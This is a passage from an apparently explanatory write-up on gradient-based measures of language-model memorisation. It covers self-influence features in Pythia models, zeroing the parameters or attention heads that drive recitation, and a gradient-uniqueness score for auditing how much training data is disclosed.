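| Features at step 10,000 | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|
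| Loss on the sequence | 84.4% |
| Sensitivity, update size and alignments | 75.0% |
| Both | 90.6% |

The combined features classified eight more sequences correctly than loss did, and reached 96.1% at step 40,000. In the largest model, their accuracy at step 10,000 was 88.3%, compared with 77.3% for loss. So the gradient features add useful information, especially in larger models. But loss was the better predictor when each was used alone, and it takes far less computation. Update size and self-alignment added little when the classifier already used loss. Sensitivity and alignment with other influences added more, which supports the idea that forgetting matters.

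They also tried to remove the memorised text from the finished models. They added up each parameter's contribution to the sequences' self-influence and set the parameters with the largest contributions to zero. In the model with 1 billion parameters, zeroing about one in 50,000 parameters was enough to stop it reproducing any of the sequences. The loss on control sequences changed by less than 0.1.

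This worked only with the word embeddings excluded. The embeddings had some of the largest influence scores, but removing them damaged the model's general performance as much as its memorisation. A parameter can therefore contribute a lot to self-influence without storing what the model memorised. TracIn-WE may still find related texts, but its scores can't show that a memorised text is stored in the embeddings.

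In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, stopped most of the recitation. This failed in larger models. Even where it works, it doesn't prove that the head stores the texts, because the head may do something that all recitation requires, such as copying from the prompt.

All these measurements depend on simulated updates. Pythia's developers didn't release the optimiser's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues inserted the sequences into a new batch at each checkpoint, estimated $v$ from 256 other texts and left out momentum. This omission is serious because, with Pythia's settings, earlier gradients make up nine-tenths of the running average that moves the parameters. The groups are also small. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed the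 word-for-word test when the team repeated it, probably because of small numerical differences.

### Allowing for what other texts teach

Another approach is to correct self-influence for what other examples already teach the model. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, define a score for example $j$ at one training step:

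$$\mathrm{GNQ}_j = g_j^\top \left( \sum_{k \neq j} g_k g_k^\top + \lambda I \right)^{-1} g_j$$

$g_j$ is the example's gradient, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Without the matrix in the middle, the score would be the squared gradient norm that TracIn uses. The matrix reduces the contribution of directions in which other examples also have large gradients.

At the start of training in the four-example model, all four gradients have length 1, so TracIn self-influence gives D the same score as the three identical examples. With $\lambda = 0.1$, gradient uniqueness gives each copy $1/2.1 \approx 0.48$ and gives D $1/0.1 = 10$. D's score is 21 times as high as each copy's, which is much closer to the leave-one-out result than equal scores are.

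Abdelghafar and colleagues prove that the sum of these scores over training limits how much the finished model can reveal about whether an example was in its training set. They also report that the score strongly predicts which sequences an attacker can extract. The proof is for plain gradient descent, so it doesn't cover AdamW.

To make the calculation practical, they compare each example only with others in the same batch. A large random batch represents common kinds of text well but will usually miss the few near-duplicates of a particular document. In the four-example model, if copy A were in a batch with D but not B or C, its score would be 10, the same as D's.
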